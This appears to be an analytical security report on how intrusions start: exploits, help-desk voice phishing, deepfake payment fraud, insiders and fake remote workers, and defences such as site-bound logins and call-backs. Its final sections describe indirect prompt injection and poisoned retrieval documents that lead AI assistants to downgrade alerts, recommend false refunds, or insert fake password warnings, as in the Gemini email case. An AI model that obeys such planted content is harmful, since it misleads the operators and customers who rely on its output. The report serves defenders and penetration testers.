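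The figures also depend on whether investigators can trace an intrusion back to its start. Mandiant calculates its shares only from cases in which it could identify the entry point. In most of its "stolen credentials" cases, the first sign of trouble is an intruder logging in with a valid account, so investigators often don't know how the intruder got the credentials. If telephone calls leave fewer traces than exploits do, both datasets will understate voice phishing. They could also understate exploits against network appliances that keep poor records.

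The two reports also draw on different sets of victims. Ransomware appears in 48% of Verizon's breaches but 13% of Mandiant's investigations. Verizon collects data in bulk on ransomware groups' activity, while Mandiant investigates cases at organisations that hire it. This difference affects the figures for how intrusions begin, because different kinds of intrusion begin in different ways. For example, 20% of Mandiant's ransomware cases began with brute force (guessing passwords until one works), a method too uncommon to get its own category in the overall figures.

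The close agreement between Verizon's 31% and Mandiant's 32% doesn't show that either figure is precise. Exploits began 51% of Mandiant's cases in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, but only 28% in the Americas. In Japan and the Asia-Pacific region, they fell from 64% to 33% in one year. A few large campaigns can change such figures substantially. Verizon has far more cases, but it has been adding contributors and collecting more data on publicly known extortion and espionage campaigns. Some of the rise in its share for exploits, from 20% to 31%, may therefore come from changes in its sources.

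Changes in categories also make the trends harder to interpret. In Verizon's data, credential abuse fell from 22% to 13% of first steps, but Verizon had added live deception to its list of possible first steps and says the figure would otherwise have been 16%. In Mandiant's cases, email phishing fell from 22% in 2022 to 14% in 2024 and 6% in 2025, while voice phishing rose to second place. This suggests that attackers moved from email to the telephone, although some of the change may be due to Mandiant refining its phishing categories for 2025 to separate live conversations from messages. Verizon found no similar shift, with phishing unchanged at 16% and live deception at about the same level as the year before. The evidence for a shift to the telephone is therefore good for Mandiant's clients but weak for organisations in general.

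### Were the perimeters strong?

The claim is that attackers go round strong defences, so the high share of exploits is evidence against it only if the exploited perimeters were strong. Neither dataset records how well each victim was defended. The closest available evidence is how quickly organisations fix flaws that attackers are known to be using.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) publishes a list of such flaws, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue. Verizon looked at scans from more than 13,000 organisations and found that they had completely fixed only 26% of the listed flaws present on their machines in 2025, down from 38% the year before. They had fixed another 58% on only some of the affected machines, and had not fixed the remaining 16% at all. For the flaws they fixed completely, the median time taken was 43 days, up from 32.

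Heavier workloads explain part of this. The median organisation had 16 listed flaws to deal with, compared with 11 in 2024. A larger set of scan records, covering more than a billion detections over four years, suggests that organisations also face a limit on how fast they can fix flaws. In every year, 60% to 70% of the listed flaws were still open a week after detection, whatever the volume and however mature the organisation's processes. After four weeks, 35% were still open in 2025, compared with 27% in 2024. Organisations fixed 63.7 million instances before CISA listed the flaw, up from 48.9 million the year before, but the total number of instances grew faster.

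Attackers can take advantage of this with old flaws. In February 2026 the list contained 1,526 flaws, and Verizon found signs that 991 of them had been exploited in the previous 12 months. Nearly half of those 991 were attacked almost every day, and 80% of the flaws attacked that often dated from before 2024. An attacker with a two-year-old exploit could therefore expect it to still work at some organisations.

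Many organisations do not have a hardened perimeter by the standard set out earlier, which requires installing the gateway vendor's fixes within days, so their attackers had no strong defence to get around. However, the evidence is indirect. The scans cover machines throughout an organisation, and a company may fix its gateway in two days but leave a flaw on an internal server for months. The scans also cover organisations in general and do not show which of them later suffered a breach.

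### Attackers who went through the perimeter anyway

Unpublished flaws are harder to reconcile with the claim, because even organisations that patch immediately cannot install a fix that does not exist. The three flaws that Mandiant encountered most often in 2025 were all of this kind, known as zero-days. They affected internet-facing servers running SAP NetWeaver, Oracle E-Business Suite and Microsoft SharePoint, which large organisations use to run their business or share documents. At least four groups had probably exploited the SAP flaw before a patch came out in April 2025. Six more exploited it afterwards, including several suspected Chinese espionage groups.

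These capable attackers attacked the perimeter directly, and not all of them were spies. Mandiant attributes the Oracle campaign to suspected members of FIN11, a criminal group with a history of finding an unpublished flaw in a widely used business product, stealing data from many of the product's users and demanding money weeks later. This attack is scalable in Herley's sense and can reach every organisation that runs the product, including those with otherwise excellent defences.

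Another reason espionage groups target devices at the edge of a network is that many of them cannot run the monitoring software that companies usually install on laptops and servers. Mandiant describes a Chinese-linked group, which it calls UNC6201, that installed remote-control malware named BRICKSTORM on network appliances from several manufacturers. The group then used valid credentials, probably captured on the appliance, to reach the servers that host a company's virtual machines. It copied the virtual machines that stored passwords and login systems, and read the copies while they were switched off to avoid setting off alarms on the originals.

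For an attacker like this, the perimeter can be both a way in and the best place to hide. In the previous section's cost model, attacking the perimeter was also the better choice for a single attempt at a very valuable target. The espionage cases are therefore evidence against the general claim that the most capable attackers avoid the perimeter, but they do not show how many of these attackers first considered and rejected using a telephone call or a supplier.

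Other espionage groups did go through suppliers. In one operation, which Mandiant links to the group UNC5221, attackers broke into a provider of online software and used its access to bypass the perimeters of a US legal organisation and a US government-sector body, where they looked for files on national security and international trade. They had entered the provider by attacking its web-facing systems, with techniques that included SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field meant for ordinary text. A supplier attack can therefore begin as a perimeter attack on another company, which may be less well defended.

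### What happens where there is little perimeter to attack

Mandiant's cloud cases are the best support for the claim in either dataset. Exploits started only 6% of them, while voice phishing, email phishing and insiders together started 52%, and third-party compromise another 17%. A company that rents a cloud service has few machines of its own to exploit. The provider maintains most of the machines and has the staff and motive to fix flaws quickly. The company still controls who can log in, and most of the attackers targeted that access.

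This pattern has other possible explanations. Two long-running voice-phishing campaigns contributed to the cloud figures, and the 23% might be lower in a year with fewer such campaigns. The figures also compare different kinds of system, with different victims and attackers, and don't show whether attackers switched to phone calls after an exploit was blocked. Still, the invoicing company's assistant runs on a hosted model and its build pipeline runs on a rented service, so the cloud column is probably a better guide than the overall one for those parts of its business.

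Comparisons between industries give at most slight support to the claim that strong perimeters send attackers elsewhere. If the claim is right, exploits should be less common in sectors that spend heavily on security. Finance fits, with exploits at 22% of first steps and phishing at 20% in Verizon's breakdown. Retail is at the other extreme, with exploits at 42% and phishing at 9%. But healthcare, which is not generally considered well patched, has an even lower exploit share than finance, at 20%. Small and medium-sized businesses have fewer resources for security, yet their exploit share of 26% is below the overall figure of 31%. Verizon also cautions that reporting rules and sample sizes differ between industries.

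### AI-enabled systems and the models of 2026

None of these figures is specific to AI-enabled systems. Breaches are counted the same way whether or not the company uses an AI assistant, and none of the entry categories is an attack on the AI component, such as prompt injection. Estimating how often those attacks happen requires other evidence. Mandiant found intruders stealing credentials for AI applications and targeting companies that develop AI, so intruders evidently use the ordinary routes to reach AI-enabled systems too.

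Attackers also use AI. Verizon worked with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to study 793 malicious users Anthropic had taken action against between March 2025 and February 2026. Of the techniques they sought help with for getting into systems, 44% involved phishing and 32% involved exploits. Yet the share of breaches that began with phishing barely changed, which Verizon takes as a sign that better-written messages may not be fooling more employees. Over 97% of the techniques in the study were already used by more than one known piece of malware. The study covers only users caught by one developer, and Anthropic rated less than 1% of them a high or critical risk, so it provides little evidence about how the most skilled attackers use AI.

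Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches became the direct result of AI. That judgement may not hold for 2026. TechTarget's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026) points out that Verizon's data predate Claude Mythos. The data also end almost a year before GPT-6 Astra's release. If such models make exploits as cheap as recent tests suggest they could, the share of breaches that begin with a software flaw is likely to rise again. Slow patching would help the attackers, since in every year of Verizon's data organisations still had most of the listed flaws open after a week.

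## How are staff deceived or recruited, and what stops it?

Even a company that patches its gateway within hours must let its staff in, so an attacker can pose as one of them. Public incident reports describe three main methods. In the first, a caller persuades a help desk to reset an employee's login. In the second, a fraudster imitates a trusted person's voice or face to support a request for money. In the third, the attacker uses an insider, either an employee who takes a bribe or a remote worker hired under a false name. A control that works well against one method can be useless against another.

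### Help-desk deception

The Co-op, a British retailer, suffered an intrusion of the first kind in April 2025. Rob Elsey, who runs its technology, described it to MPs in the Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). The attacker impersonated an employee, answered several security questions correctly and got the employee's account reset. Misuse began about an hour later. The Co-op's monitoring software restricted the account within minutes, and staff spent the next 12 to 24 hours locking accounts. The following Thursday, software on the network tried to contact a site that the attackers used, a common step before ransomware arrives, and the company's defences blocked it. The Co-op rebuilt about 40 key machines and restored service after about two weeks. It avoided ransomware, but the attackers copied members' names, contact details and dates of birth.

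Archie Norman, the chairman of Marks and Spencer, told the Business and Trade Sub-Committee on the same day that intruders had entered his company on 17 April through "sophisticated impersonation", partly via a third party. The company discovered them two days later. Norman put the lost profit at £300 million before insurance and other recoveries. TechTarget's *Real-world AI voice cloning attack* lists Marks and Spencer among the companies whose help desks the criminal group Scattered Spider has targeted. Marks and Spencer had to stop selling online for weeks, while the Co-op kept its online business running throughout. The Co-op had detected the misuse sooner and kept its systems in separate zones, which Norman said was hard to do with his company's mixture of old and new systems. Two cases are too few to show which difference mattered more.

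An intruder with a working account often goes straight to the company's rented cloud services. Mandiant has tracked a group it calls UNC3944, which overlaps with Scattered Spider, using help desks to bypass multi-factor authentication and get into such services. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, the group's callers pose as employees who need a new password and a change to their multi-factor authentication. If the help desk agrees to both, the attacker can register his own phone and log in as the employee. Mandiant recommends putting all cloud services behind one central login, which makes access easier to control and monitor but also means that a single reset can open every service the employee uses.

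Attackers also pose as the help desk. In a campaign that Google's threat researchers described in August 2026, callers told staff at financial firms to carry out a routine security task, such as updating their authentication, and sent them to a fake login page with the company's name on it. Biometric Update's *Wall Street vishing attacks expose voice as a weak link* explains that software behind the page passed the employee's password to the real login service and tried to capture the second factor too. Once inside, the attackers registered their own authentication devices and used scripts to copy large amounts of data from cloud services. They prepared fake pages for more than 200 companies in about five weeks. Many of those companies may have lost nothing. Two Sigma, one of the hedge funds involved, said it had no indication that the attackers had affected its data or systems.

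As described earlier, Herley argued that deceiving people by telephone is hard to do on a large scale because the caller has to research each victim. Recent cases weaken that argument. Help Net Security's *Fake IT help desk callers got by on little more than names* (2026) describes several intrusions that Cisco's incident-response team handled in the third quarter of 2026. The callers seemed to know little beyond names and email addresses, and they tried staff of all kinds until someone agreed to open a remote-support session. One of those sessions ended in ransomware. In another case, the victim dialled a fake support number from a browser pop-up that did not imitate the victim's employer. Hurley's *How one telecom company handled phone phishing and a CEO faker* reports that the security company CrowdStrike counted twice as many voice-phishing incidents in the first half of 2026 as in the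 previous six months. Calls that need so little preparation have a low cost for the attacker, and in the earlier cost model, low cost made the help desk the best route.

### Cloned voices and faces

In February 2024, a finance worker at the engineering firm Arup joined a video call with AI-generated fakes of the chief financial officer and other executives. The worker made 15 transfers totalling $25.6 million before discovering the fraud, according to CIOL's *AI Becomes A Weapon as Cyberattacks Jump 18% Globally In 2025*. The fraudsters did not need to steal a login because the worker already had the authority to pay. Whoever controls a call can fake everyone on it, even though seeing several familiar faces may feel like confirmation from several people.

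A larger fraud began in February 2026 at Fideuram, the private banking arm of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) relies on two unnamed sources, and both banks declined to comment. Fideuram's chairman received a WhatsApp message that appeared to come from Intesa's chief executive and asked for urgent help with an overseas transaction. A caller who appeared to be a senior partner at a well-known law firm then confirmed the instruction by phone, in a voice the sources say was cloned. The chairman had his finance department arrange transfers of €95 million, mostly to accounts in China and Hong Kong. Fideuram soon noticed irregularities and alerted other banks and the authorities, who recovered roughly €53 million. The sources say about €36 million is still missing, which leaves about €6 million unexplained.

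The Fideuram fraudsters supplied the confirmation themselves. A cautious person who receives a strange message may want to hear from somebody else before acting, and here a caller posing as the lawyer rang without being asked. The voice only had to convince a chairman who already believed that his chief executive needed help, rather than someone who spoke to the lawyer every day.

Other attempts have failed. CIOL reports that a caller imitated the voice and southern Italian accent of Ferrari's chief executive, but an executive ended the conversation after asking a question that only the chief executive could have answered. The imitation seems to have been good, but the executive's check did not depend on how the caller sounded. Suspicious employees stopped a similar attempt at WPP, a communications company. ITPro's *Deepfake voice calls are taking off, here's what to do* describes an attempt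 at the software company LastPass, which an employee reported after receiving calls, texts and a voicemail in the chief executive's name.

It is harder to say how often a cloned voice fools people. The security company McAfee found that three seconds of audio were enough for an 85% voice match, but that score does not measure what proportion of listeners would be deceived. TechTarget describes an authorised test in which an ethical hacker cloned an IT manager's voice and called a senior leader who had been with the company for 15 years. The leader completed the login prompt and gave the hacker access to his email. The method can therefore work on an experienced employee, but a single test cannot show how often it would.

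Surveys give some idea of how common such calls are. Gartner, a research company, found that 41% of corporate security chiefs had seen attempted deception in phone calls with employees in the past year, and 36% had seen it in video calls. In a survey of 5,000 adults that Hurley cites, about 36% said they had received a deepfake call, and 29% of those said the caller had posed as a colleague or employer. These answers depend on people recognising a fake. Someone completely fooled by a cloned voice would not report it, and someone else might mistake a bad line for a deepfake.

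Many calls probably involve no voice cloning. Gartner described the 2026 attacks on hedge funds as AI-powered, but Biometric Update points out that Google's account of the campaign does not confirm any AI-generated voices. An employee who has never spoken to the help desk does not know what its staff should sound like. *A Familiar Voice At The Castle Gate* (2026), from the law firm Dickinson Wright, says that a confident voice and the right names are often enough, and that AI mainly reduces the time an attacker spends on research and impersonation. Cloning helps an attacker most when the victim knows the impersonated person well, as a finance worker knows the chief financial officer.

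### False employees, bribes and shared access

North Korea places IT workers in foreign companies under false identities, mainly to earn money for the government. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*, published in April 2026, describes one such operation. Between about 2021 and October 2024, its members used the stolen identities of more than 80 Americans to get remote jobs at over 100 US companies. The employers sent laptops to US addresses, and paid helpers kept hundreds of them running in homes that investigators call laptop farms. The helpers attached hardware that let workers overseas control the laptops, so the workers appeared to be in the United States.

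The operation brought in more than $5 million, or roughly $50,000 per company, so most of these workers were probably after a salary rather than the employer's secrets. But the job also gave them access to source code and internal data. One of them took files under US arms-export controls from a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. A manager has little reason to suspect a false employee who does his job, and these workers can stay for a long time. Mandiant gives a median of 122 days before detection, the same as for espionage, and Help Net Security notes that several stayed for more than a year.

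North Korean IT workers continued to get hired under false identities through 2026. The Korea Times' *Suspected N. Korean IT worker found at S. Korean firm* (2026) reports that US authorities searched more than 40 suspected laptop farms in Texas and seized about 187 devices, in a scheme involving more than 70 companies. In July the FBI found a North Korean working for a US federal agency, according to IBTimes UK's *FBI Probe Reveals North Korean IT Contractor Worked for US Federal Agency*. An FBI official said such workers now use AI to write CVs, forge identity documents and get through video interviews. A hiring manager who relies on a video call can therefore be deceived, as the finance worker at Arup was.

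An attacker who cannot place a worker inside a company can try to bribe an existing employee. At the invoicing company, a bribed support employee could use her own login to copy customer records that her job allows her to open. Bribery costs money, and the employee may report the offer, but the attacker does not have to deceive anyone or get past login controls.

Insiders can also let outsiders in without a bribe, as happened at Anthropic in 2026. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* relays a Bloomberg report that members of a private online group used Claude Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. Anthropic had limited the model to selected partners because it thought the model could enable dangerous cyberattacks. One member of the group was an Anthropic contractor, and the others used that person's credentials to get in. Tom's Hardware's *How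 a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* adds that they guessed the model's online location from Anthropic's naming habits, which they knew from a data breach at Mercor, a recruitment company that works with AI developers. The group reportedly used the model for harmless tasks such as building simple websites. Anthropic was still investigating, but had found no sign that the access extended beyond the contractor's environment.

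The Mythos case fits fairly well with the idea that attackers go round strong defences, since the group reached a closely guarded model without exploiting a software flaw. The North Korean cases fit less well, because someone who wants a salary has to get a job however strong or weak the employer's defences are.

### Which defence stops which method?

The table shows how five common defences apply to each of the three methods. "Login fraud" includes calls to the help desk and calls from a fake help desk.

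| Defence | Login fraud | Cloned voice or face | Insider or false employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login bound to the genuine site | Stops fake login pages, but not help-desk resets | No effect, because the victim uses her own login | No effect, because the login is valid |
| Call-back to a known number | Stops most false reset requests | Stops most false payment requests | No effect |
| Two-person approval | Limits what one stolen account can do | Stops the payment if the second person checks it independently | Stops an insider acting alone |
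| Narrow permissions | Limits the damage | Limits the size of a payment | Limits what the insider can copy or change |
| Training | Helps some staff to refuse or report a call | Same | Little effect, except on colleagues and hiring managers |

### Why a reset can undo strong authentication

Cisco's responders recommend a login method that follows the FIDO2 and WebAuthn standards. When an employee registers a hardware key or laptop with a website, the device creates a pair of linked cryptographic keys, keeps the private one and gives the site the public one. At each later login, the site sends a random challenge, the browser adds the address of the site it is visiting, and the device signs the result. The site then checks the signature and the address. On a fake page the address is wrong, so the attacker gets nothing that works on the real site. The main advantage over a code or a phone prompt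 is that the employee does not have to spot the fake.

This protects only the normal login. People lose keys and break phones, so every company needs some way to restore their access, and in many companies that means calling the help desk. Suppose an attacker's chance of getting through the normal login is *p<sub>L</sub>* and the chance of obtaining a false reset is *p<sub>R</sub>*. If the attacker tries both and the two attempts are independent, the chance of taking over the account is

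$$P = 1 - (1 - p_L)(1 - p_R)$$

With *p<sub>L</sub>* at 0.3 and *p<sub>R</sub>* at 0.2, *P* is 0.44. If the company introduces site-bound logins and cuts *p<sub>L</sub>* to 0.01, *P* falls only to 0.21, because the help desk still grants one false request in five. Almost all the remaining risk then comes from the reset, and buying better keys will do very little to reduce it. Cutting *p<sub>R</sub>* to 0.02 as well brings *P* down to 0.03.

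Help desks often check who is calling by asking questions, but a fixed list of questions becomes weaker with every leak. National Law Review's *Call Center Attacks* suggests asking for internal information that only employees would have. However, the Co-op's attacker answered the security questions correctly, and the people who reached Mythos had learned Anthropic's naming habits from another company's breach. The question that saved Ferrari worked because it was personal and the caller could not prepare for it, but a help desk that serves thousands of strangers cannot easily ask such questions. A company can reduce the number of resets by giving each employee a spare key in advance, and can require the remaining resets to be done in person or confirmed by a manager. Employees who lose a key on a business trip will wait longer, and the company has to accept that delay even when the caller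 sounds important and annoyed.

Some attacks get round a site-bound login without a reset. In a 2025 campaign that Help Net Security describes, callers persuaded staff to authorise attacker-controlled versions of legitimate cloud applications. National Law Review mentions another method, in which the victim enters a code that gives the attacker's device access. Both can happen on the genuine site, so the address check passes. A remote-support session also gets round the login, because the attacker works on a computer where the employee has already logged in. Companies can close some of these gaps by letting only administrators approve new applications and by blocking remote-support tools that the real help desk does not use. Callers in the August 2026 campaign sometimes said they were helping staff to enrol a new passkey, a form of site-bound login, so moving to a stronger method can give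 attackers a plausible reason to call.

### Call-backs and second approvals

A call-back check means ending the conversation and ringing the supposed requester on a number from the company's own records. It works against a forged caller ID, because forging changes the number shown on an incoming call but not where an outgoing call goes. It also works against a perfect voice clone, since nobody has to judge the voice. It fails if the attacker has taken over the real person's phone or changed the number in the records. An incoming call from a second person, like the one from Fideuram's supposed lawyer, does not replace this check.

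DirecTech, an American company that manages IT for others, requires employees to confirm a caller's identity on a second, internal channel that the company records. It introduced the rule after a fraudster posing as its chief executive nearly obtained $500 in gift cards. Hurley reports that the fraudster's emails had failed, but that the receptionist was ready to buy the cards after a phone call. DirecTech also blocked the network the calls came from, because the callers often changed numbers but could not easily change networks. The block stopped those callers, but Hurley notes that others can disguise their location.

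Two-person approval requires a second employee to agree before a payment, refund or software release goes ahead. It gives little protection if the second person trusts the first without checking. Fideuram's chairman was sincere when he asked for the transfers, so the finance department could have questioned him without detecting dishonesty, and someone had to ask the chief executive directly. At Arup, the worker made 15 transfers averaging $1.7 million each, so an independent check of each would have given the company many chances to stop the fraud before most of the money had gone.

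The same rule limits insiders. If a colleague had to review each release, a bribed engineer at the invoicing company could not publish malicious code alone, although a busy colleague might miss a well-hidden change. Two insiders working together could defeat the rule. One attacker with two stolen accounts could also defeat it, which is plausible if the same help desk can reset both accounts.

### Permissions for people who are already inside

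Narrow permissions limit the damage from all three methods, but they rarely prevent the attack. Mandiant recommends strict limits on what each account may do because live deception so often gets past multi-factor authentication. A support employee at the invoicing company needs to open the record of the customer she is helping, but not to export the whole database. If her account can't export it, a caller who takes over the account will have to copy records one at a time, which gives monitoring software longer to raise an alarm.

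Developers are harder to restrict because their work requires broad access. Cisco's responders investigated an employee who got a job using false credentials and then used privileged access to install two AI coding tools, GitHub Copilot CLI and Claude Code. They found no evidence of malicious activity or theft, but the employee could copy code repositories and connect to databases, and the tools could have automated any misuse of that access. In another case, the responders saw an attacker search a Mac's password store for Claude Code credentials. Such credentials can be as valuable as an employee's password if the tool can reach the same code and data.

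The invoicing company's support assistant raises a similar problem if it can search every internal document on behalf of any employee. A person who takes over the most junior support account, or bribes its owner, can ask the assistant for documents that the employee could not open herself. The company can prevent this by applying the employee's own permissions to each search.

The best time to stop false employees is before they receive any access. The Justice Department's announcement includes FBI advice to strengthen remote hiring checks and monitor company data closely. A company could also require new staff to collect their laptops in person and show identity documents. Posting a hardware key would not help much, because it would go to the same laptop farm as the computer, where a paid helper could press its button whenever the worker abroad needed to log in.

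### What training adds

Many companies send their own staff fake phishing emails and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), a long-running experiment in a large company, compared employees who were sent to a training page after a dangerous click with employees who were not. A specialist company had designed the voluntary training according to accepted guidelines, but it did not help employees detect later phishing emails. In the training group, 801 people fell for two or more of the emails, compared with 647 in the group that received no training.

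The researchers concluded that this form of training may even make people more susceptible. This surprising result calls for caution because the comparison depends on the people who clicked repeatedly. Many participants never saw the training page, or saw it only after their one dangerous click. The study also did not test mandatory training, and it covered email rather than telephone calls. It is still a good reason to doubt that a lesson after each mistake will protect a company, especially since the lesson followed industry advice.

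Email exercises also prepare people for the wrong channel if attackers prefer the telephone. Dickinson Wright cites a Verizon finding that, in simulated attacks, lures sent by text message and phone call worked about 40% more often than those sent by email. If 10 people at a company of 200 would fall for an email, about 14 would fall for a text or call, and an attacker looking for a login may need only one.

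Training can still help if it teaches staff a procedure instead of asking them to recognise a fake. A help-desk worker can learn to refuse every reset that fails the required checks, however convincing the caller, and a finance worker can learn to ring back before paying. The employee at LastPass helped just by reporting the messages. These rules only work if senior managers accept them too, because a receptionist who expects trouble for putting the chief executive on hold will probably buy the gift cards an impostor asks for.

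## Can an operator be misled through the AI system's own output?

An attacker can mislead an employee without contacting her, by changing what her company's AI reads. She then gets a false summary, ranking or alert from a tool she uses every day. Checks against impostors are little help, because there is no caller to ring back and she has logged in to the genuine system as herself.

Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Raouf (2026), in *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, describe a hypothetical security team whose AI assistant summarises alerts, looks up information about threats and recommends how seriously to treat each incident. An attacker plants instructions in material that the assistant later looks up, which is an indirect prompt injection. The assistant follows the instructions and gives a serious incident a low rating, so no analyst sees it. Allahbakhsh and colleagues argue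 that penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their own systems, should count this as a successful attack even though the attacker has not stolen a password or broken into a server. They would count a model's mistake only if a realistic attacker could cause it and it defeats the system's purpose.

### A refund based on a false document

Suppose a data vendor supplies some of the help articles that the invoicing company's assistant searches. An attacker gets a false article into the vendor's collection. It says that a certain tax error entitles a customer to a refund of a year's fees. He then opens an account, waits a few weeks and emails to complain about that error. The assistant finds the article and recommends a refund of $600. The support employee sees the customer's name, the amount, the words "matches refund policy" and an "approve" button, which she clicks.

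The article in this example contains a false statement about company policy but no instruction to the assistant. A filter that looks for hidden commands would find none, and the assistant has summarised the article correctly.

The employee wasn't careless either. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice when other evidence should raise doubts, and she had no other evidence. Training her to be more sceptical would not help her work out which refunds to refuse. Automation bias would be the problem if her screen also showed the real policy and she skipped it or trusted the recommendation anyway.

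Researchers divide the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person misses something the machine did not flag. Approving the false refund resembles an error of commission, and overlooking the downgraded security alert resembles an error of omission.

### How often do people follow wrong advice?

Some of the largest effects come from radiology. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms using suggestions supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested the effect of false alarms on nine readers, using brain scans from 20 cases. The table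 gives both studies' results by reader experience.

| Experience | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Brain scans rated unremarkable, no AI | Brain scans rated unremarkable, false AI alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

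Experience helped in both studies, but it protected readers fully only in the smaller one, where each experience group had very few people. The mammography figures compare right advice with wrong advice, so part of the gap exists because right suggestions helped readers. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, also points out that the suggestions were simulated and the figures do not carry over directly to practice. But the ten correct suggestions at the start have a parallel at the invoicing company, where the assistant may have been right for months before the false article arrives.

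Errors of omission can be just as serious. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, from the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes a study in which the AI failed to flag some cancers. The median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71% to 39%. Readers also looked at the suspicious areas less often and for less time, so they seem to have searched less carefully. An analyst might do the same with an alert marked "low priority".

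Experiments with language models have found smaller but substantial effects. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in mid-2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician. One group received recommendations without errors and scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning. The other group, whose recommendations contained deliberate errors in three cases, scored 73.3%. Half of the second group's recommendations were sound, so the drop on the flawed cases alone was probably larger.

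People followed wrong advice much less often in two other experiments. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, they abandoned a correct judgement for a wrong one. In another 29, they corrected their own mistake.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, then offered them advice from a supposed AI or human analyst. People who knew least about AI had a 20% chance of switching their answer after AI advice. The chance peaked at 25% among those who knew somewhat more and fell to 16% among those who knew most. These figures include switches to correct answers, so they measure reliance on AI rather than error.

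In a follow-up, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. When the AI was wrong and the participant could have checked the answer by eye, the estimated chance of switching to the wrong answer was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' education and experience with AI may explain the difference. But the cadets had identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, compared with 52% for the public, which is barely better than guessing between two options. The analysis adjusted for practice scores, but someone who cannot do a task has good reason to take advice. The trial in Pakistan also shows that training people on AI doesn't remove the problem.

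In the tissue and aircraft experiments, participants gave their own answer before they saw any advice. This may partly explain the lower rates, although the tasks differed in many other ways. The invoicing company's employee, by contrast, sees the recommendation first.

AI summaries influence ordinary readers too. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) found that people who saw an AI summary on a disputed public issue moved towards its position, compared with people who saw none. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, showed 278 people descriptions of four products, followed by an AI summary and customer reviews in varying order. On a five-point scale, the summary moved attitudes in its direction by about 0.9 points when it came before the reviews, but only about 0.4 when it came after. Participants often underestimated how much it had influenced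 them.

### Do attackers exploit this?

In all these experiments, the researchers supplied the advice themselves. The results are good evidence that people can follow wrong advice, but they don't show how often attackers get such advice to them.

Very few cases have been documented, and the clearest is a researcher's demonstration. TechBriefly (2025) reported in July that Marco Figueroa had found a way to manipulate Google's Gemini assistant by placing instructions in an email that the recipient could not see. When the recipient asked for a summary of the email, it included a false warning that her password had been compromised and a support number to call. Android Authority notes that the recipient would probably take the warning as genuine because the text behind it was hidden. Figueroa disclosed the weakness through 0din, a Mozilla programme that rewards people for reporting flaws in AI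 products. Google said it had seen no evidence of real attacks of this kind.

Real cases could also be hard to recognise. If a victim rang the number in the false warning, the rest would be ordinary telephone fraud, and an investigator might record only the call. The false refund would probably be recorded as an employee's mistake, if anyone noticed it. Attackers may also have little reason to use this method. Someone who can get a password by calling the help desk does not need to plant a document, wait for the assistant to find it and hope that an employee acts on it. The attack makes more sense for a criminal who can use one false article to claim many refunds.

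### What human review still catches

Companies often answer these concerns by saying that a person approves every important decision, and this review does catch many ordinary errors. West Point cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer less than a tenth of the time, and a support employee will often notice that the assistant has doubled an amount or confused two customers. If the assistant accidentally recommends 10 wrong refunds a month and the employee stops six, the company has good reason to keep her in the process even if nobody ever attacks it.

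Removing the AI might not make decisions safer. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, in which correct AI advice made them much more likely to decide correctly, while incorrect advice made them less accurate than they were without AI. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised trial from the same year in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second.

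However, a reviewer's record of catching accidental errors is a poor guide to how well she will catch an attacker's. Accidental errors are sometimes absurd, while an attacker can choose one that looks routine and repeat it. Fifty refunds based on the same false article might each look reasonable to an employee who sees them one at a time over several weeks. A weekly count of refunds by reason could expose the pattern even if the employee had approved every one.

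### What makes review a real safeguard

AHRQ, the US agency that studies healthcare quality, warns that human review depends on reviewers being effective and consistent, which they sometimes are not. How well they review depends heavily on what the company gives them to work with.

Most importantly, the employee needs evidence they can check without relying on the AI. For a refund, this could be the customer's invoice and the official policy, kept where only the finance team can edit it. The check also has to be easy, because people defer to AI more when its advice is difficult to verify. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which explanations sometimes increased over-reliance, but reduced it when checking the AI's answer was easier than doing the task alone. A link to the relevant line of the policy would therefore probably help more than a fluent explanation from the assistant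 of why the refund is due.

Showing operators the sources helps for the same reason. In the product experiment, when the summary and the reviews disagreed, participants sided more with the reviews, so people can correct a misleading summary if they see its sources. This fails if the attacker wrote the source. A link to the false article would make the refund look better supported, unless the screen also showed that the article came from an outside vendor last week and that nobody at the company had approved it.

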